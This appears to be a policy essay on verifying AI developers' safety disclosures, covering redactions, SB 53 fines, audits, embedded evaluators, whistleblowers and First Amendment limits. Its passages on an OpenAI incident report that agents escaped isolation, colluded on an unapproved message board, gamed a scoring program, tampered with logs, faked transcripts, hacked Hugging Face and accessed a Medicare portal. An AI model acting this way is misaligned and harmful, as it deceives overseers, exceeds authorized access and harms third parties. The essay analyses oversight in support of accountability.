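Developers should also mark which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic did this in an earlier pilot report, according to the LessWrong post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*. Readers can then accept the rest of the argument without trusting the hidden evidence.

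### Do developers withhold too much?

Companies can easily claim that embarrassing information is a security risk, and outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the original text. There is very little evidence on how often this happens. METR's review covers five redactions by a company that chose to have them checked, so it is weak evidence about companies that haven't. Even at Anthropic, the contents list of the first *Risk Report* under its new policy, from February 2026, lists one entry only as "Appendix redacted", so readers of the list can't tell what the appendix is about or whether the secrecy is reasonable.

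Anthropic requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a model above the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The company's responsible scaling officer, chief executive, board or governing trust decides whether the redactions go that far. The trust can request a review in other cases, but a heavily redacted chapter on biological weapons would not automatically get one if the model was below the threshold.

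An unnecessary redaction already breaks California's law, but people outside the company can't easily tell when a redaction is unnecessary. Developers should publish a list of redactions with each report, giving the ground for each one, its approximate length and the date of its next review. The length matters because the number of redactions doesn't show how much text was removed.

A regulator could then check a random sample of the redactions against the originals. If a developer made 100 redactions and 20 were unjustified, checking ten at random would catch at least one of them about 90% of the time. The regulator should order the developer to publish whatever it had no good reason to withhold, and check more of its redactions the next time.

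## How readers can know that a disclosure is true

A regulator that compares a redacted document with the original can tell whether the developer removed too much, but not whether the remaining text is true. Readers have the same problem with everything a developer publishes, because the developer gains customers and investors when people believe its models are safe.

### What an unchecked claim is worth

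Suppose developers test 100 models, and 20 of them have crossed a dangerous threshold. The developers of the other 80 truthfully say that their models are below it. If nobody checks, the developers of 18 of the 20 dangerous models say the same, because they are lying or tested badly. Readers then see 98 reassuring statements, of which 18 (about 18%) are false. They would have put each model's risk at 20% without reading the statements, so they learn almost nothing from them.

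If outside checks led all but two of those 20 developers to admit the truth, readers would see 82 reassuring statements, and only two (about 2%) would be false. The wording would be the same as before, but developers with dangerous models would make the claim less often.

Even when no one has checked it, an admission is more believable if it hurts the developer, like OpenAI's admission about GPT-6 Astra and its monitors. But developers have little reason to volunteer many such admissions.

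### Fines for false statements

California's SB 53 bars AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their safety frameworks. The law exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed its model was safe but had skipped the obvious tests would probably not qualify for the exemption.

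The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Anthropic earns that much in minutes. Illinois sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so a clinic that relied on a false statement can't sue under it (National Law Review).

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. On turnover of $47 billion, roughly the yearly rate that Anthropic stated in May 2026, the maximum fine would be $1.41 billion.

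Suppose a false claim lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million, and a regulator has a 20% chance of proving the claim false. A $1 million fine would then cost the developer $200,000 on average, so lying would still be profitable. The fine would have to exceed $250 million ($50 million ÷ 0.2) for the developer to lose money on average. The European maximum is well above that. California's fines could get closer if a court counted every repetition of the claim as a separate violation, and bad publicity might cost the developer more than either fine.

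The European Commission can fine developers for breaching their duties under the AI Act or for giving misleading answers to its questions. A false claim in a blog post would not necessarily lead to a fine. California's ban on false statements does cover blog posts, but only statements about catastrophic risk.

### Two accusations against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas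 Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

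The accusation is plausible but hard to prove. A developer whose rule can be read in two ways has grounds to argue that it acted in good faith, so a vague framework also makes false claims of compliance hard to punish. OpenAI's weakest point is timing, because it explained its reading of the rule in the same document that announced the release, so nobody outside the company could object beforehand. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

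California's lawsuit of November 16 relies on older, broader laws. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The Unfair Competition Law covers any fraudulent business practice, so the state doesn't have to show that a statement concerned a catastrophe.

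One allegation in California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a claim that someone can check. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has since admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, NPR reports. A court could compare the promise of constant oversight with the monitoring records, but it would have much more difficulty judging a promise to take safety seriously.

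OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the claims. At least eight other states were already suing the company, but over its chatbot's effects on users.

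California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence at the end of September. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI handed over little beyond public information, "self-serving blog posts" and several dozen redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the case goes ahead, the court can order the company to produce records, and the public may learn more from them than from the penalties.

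Enforcement also requires people who understand the records. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes the attorney general's plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The attorney general's office said in October that it was investigating OpenAI and monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

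### What auditors will check

An auditor can look for false statements before anyone complains, whereas a fine comes after someone has found one. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of large developers' compliance and internal controls. Auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and have no financial conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version and a summary, and send both to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

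An audit of compliance can check factual claims. Suppose a developer says that its staff reviewed every monitoring alert within an hour. The auditor picks 100 of the year's 50,000 alerts at random and looks up the times. If staff were late for 1% of the alerts, the sample will include at least one late review about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 alerts, the chance rises to 95%. The auditor has to choose the sample, because the developer could leave out late reviews. An audit of compliance does not show that a model is safe, because a developer can comply perfectly with a lax framework.

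Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with auditors. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to enrol in a state register and lets people report misconduct by enrolled auditors. SB 813, as introduced, proposed having state-approved private organisations certify AI models and giving developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. The register is the safer idea. If a certificate helps a developer defeat a victim's lawsuit, developers will want the most lenient certifier, and the victim will have had no say in the choice.

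The White House accord, which leaders of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, also promises an external auditor. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a "statement of principles" that the companies follow voluntarily. No regulator can use it to make a company open its records or publish an unfavourable finding.

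| Check | What outsiders examine | Who pays them | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company, unless it arranges otherwise | Whatever the company agrees to publish |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | How agents behaved around the Hugging Face attack | Not OpenAI | A 91-page report, after OpenAI's redactions |

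### What outside investigators saw at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best available test of what outsiders can learn by working inside a developer. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR says OpenAI did not pay it, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

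The investigators added a good deal to OpenAI's account. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the hacking test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats and tried to tamper with logs.

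OpenAI first reported, in July, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. A developer that accepts the first explanation will protect the solutions, even though agents trying to fool the scorer may attack anyone who holds its code.

The investigators also quoted the agents' reasoning. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of it. Quotations let readers judge for themselves whether an agent meant to deceive, rather than having to trust the company's paraphrase.

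OpenAI's report revealed more about training. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes an agent that exploited a flaw to read a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the program, and received a reward for completing the task. OpenAI acknowledged that it had sometimes rewarded agents for such behaviour, which could teach them to repeat it. OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings (OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*).

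The main weakness of the outside investigation was that OpenAI set its limits. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked the investigators to look only at events from July 7 to 13. Their report gives a somewhat longer period, starting on June 26. Both periods leave out June 18, when an OpenAI agent accessed the Australian Medicare portal, and the irregular activity OpenAI detected in May. An investigator free to examine earlier events might have found the Medicare case weeks before the Australian government heard of it.

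Even full access to the records might not be enough to verify a disclosure. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were fake, according to noze. The agents under investigation had written some of the evidence, although auditors normally treat a company's computer logs as more reliable than its press statements. Developers therefore need to keep copies of logs where agents can't reach them, and auditors should check that they do.

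A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, granted by law if necessary. METR has a milder proposal. It wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

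The commenter is right about severe incidents. A developer whose agents have attacked another company shouldn't be able to tell investigators which week to examine, just as an airline can't after a crash. METR's approach is more practical for the many smaller events, because a few dozen specialists could not investigate every escaped agent.

### Evaluators who stay

Six days is a short time to understand a company's tests. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and can watch decisions as people make them, instead of reconstructing them after an accident.

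Both pledges are voluntary, so either company could limit the evaluators' access or end the arrangement. The evaluators might also grow too close to the people they work beside every day, or avoid criticism that could cost them their access. Four terms would make the arrangement more useful to outsiders:

- The evaluators, not the developer, choose what to examine, including models that the company hasn't released.
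- The developer can redact a passage on stated grounds, but can't veto a conclusion.
- The evaluators publish a list of the requests that the developer refused.
- The contract runs for a fixed period, and the developer can't end it early because of an unwelcome finding.

The list of refusals matters most. If the evaluators had asked for the records of June 18 and OpenAI had refused, readers would at least have known to be suspicious about those records.

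A court could make outside oversight compulsory. Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an injunction would give an overseer much more power than any pledge, though a judge may hesitate to halt a company's main business before a trial.

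### Employees as a check

Employees know things that an auditor may never think to ask about. Suppose a developer's published framework requires a second team to approve every release, and managers skip the approval one weekend to meet a deadline. The engineer who was waiting for the approval would know on Monday, whereas an auditor might not find out until a year later.

Illinois bans retaliation against covered employees who report a substantial danger to public safety from catastrophic risk, or any violation of the law. Large developers must also set up a channel for anonymous reports inside the company and tell employees about their rights. These rules make a false claim riskier for the company, because it can't be sure that everyone who knows the truth will keep quiet.

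California's protections are narrower, covering mainly employees whose job is to deal with safety risks. A programmer on another team who noticed that a monitoring system was switched off might not qualify. Employees also hesitate to report problems for reasons that a ban on retaliation doesn't remove. A specialist in a small industry may fear that no other company will hire someone who went to the authorities, and it is hard to prove why a job application failed.

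A report from one employee can be mistaken or come from a personal grievance, so it should prompt an investigation but not decide the outcome. California's attorney general's office has asked anyone with information relevant to its case against OpenAI to come forward (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). Unlike the public, the office can compare their accounts with the company's records.

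### Trust, but verify

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report defends an approach in which the law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold most of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims. Ziosi and her co-writers argue that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may act too late if they wait for proof. They say this approach helps because disclosure produces evidence in the meantime.

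The argument is persuasive, but it depends on someone checking what developers disclose. SB 53 no longer has its original audit requirement, so it relies far more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. The report recognises that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation. Until that happens, legislators will learn about AI largely from the companies they may want to regulate.

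One objection to more checking is the cost. If an annual audit needed 20 specialists working full-time for a year at $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million. That is about 0.02% of revenue for a developer with $47 billion in revenue. A developer just above the $500 million threshold would pay about 2%, which is substantial for a company that may be losing money. Auditors could reduce the cost by checking fewer claims at smaller developers, as long as the auditors still chose which ones.

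A shortage of qualified people is harder to fix with money. Auditors have to understand frontier models, and most people who have that knowledge work for developers, used to, or may want to. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report, one has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and another to the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves don't suggest that they wrote anything dishonest, but Illinois may struggle to find enough expert auditors without conflicts of interest by 2028.

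The most serious objection to audits is that an auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Their 2013 study found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

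The main parts of the design would carry over to AI, although judging a safety framework is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney and repeating an audit would cost more. Developers could pay into a fund according to their size, and a state agency could assign auditors at random and have a second team recheck a few claims. Because there are only a few frontier developers, random assignment would sometimes match an auditor with a former employer, so the agency would have to exclude those pairings.

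### Can the government compel these statements?

Even a well-designed disclosure law can fail in an American court, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The test the judges apply determines how strict that limit is.

| Test | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Rational basis | A legitimate reason for the rule |
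| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances |
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a rule that is narrowly tailored to it |

Judges usually give commercial speech, roughly speech connected with business transactions, less protection than political opinion. They therefore tend to uphold disclosure laws if they regard the required statement as commercial.

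On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges saw these reports as factual statements that matter to investors, and applied intermediate scrutiny. They applied strict scrutiny to the duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers, and to a separate law requiring reports on climate-related financial risk, and found that both probably fail that test.

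The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about climate disclosures is important for AI. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court objected to making companies predict uncertain events, such as future legislation, and say how climate change should affect their strategy. The court regarded these as value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject. It was ruling on a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block a law during a lawsuit, so it decided only who was likely to win.

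Nobody has applied this reasoning to SB 53 yet, and AI differs from climate policy in ways that could change the outcome. If courts did apply it, the number of tests a developer ran, the results and the incidents its own agents caused would be most like a company's own emissions, so the duties to disclose them should be fairly safe from legal challenge. Harm that customers cause with a model is more like the emissions of a company's suppliers and customers. A summary of catastrophic risk is in between. It involves predictions, like the climate risk reports, but SB 53 requires the results of assessments the developer makes under its own framework and doesn't require the developer to say how society should respond to AI.

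Requiring disclosure for third parties is especially hard to defend under this ruling. The majority treated emissions figures as commercial speech partly because they bear on investors' transactions, and a clinic that never bought a model has no transaction with its developer. California would probably have to argue that customers and investors need the same facts that third parties do. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that one of the three judges, Mark Bennett, wrote in a partial dissent that emissions figures don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful.

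The court accepted that reducing emissions is a substantial state interest, and it credited studies in which mandatory reporting had cut them by about 7% to 8%. No comparable studies exist for frontier AI, which is another reason to collect incident data before new duties begin. But the court rejected California's claim that it needed the law to prevent misleading statements, because the state hadn't shown that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people. If California wins its case against OpenAI, the case could provide some of that proof for AI.

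The same appeals court already has a case about AI, in which Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argues that the law compels speech, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague. In March 2026 a district judge refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the summaries help people decide whether to use a model or rely on information it produces. That group is slightly wider than the people who buy a model, but it still doesn't include someone whose computer an agent breaks into.

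The appeals judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position at a hearing on November 18, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warned in July that a broad ruling for the company could also threaten SB 53 and the laws in Illinois and New York. Supporters of those laws think this unlikely, but they worry that repeated requests for injunctions could suspend the laws at unpredictable times while models continue to improve.

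Courts might strike down duties to disclose under the First Amendment. Legislators can reduce that risk by requiring facts about what a developer did and observed, such as counts, dates and test conditions, and leaving broader judgements optional. Auditors can also check such facts more easily. Bans on false statements are more likely to survive a challenge, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. But if courts struck down the duties to disclose and left only those bans, a developer could avoid liability by publishing nothing.
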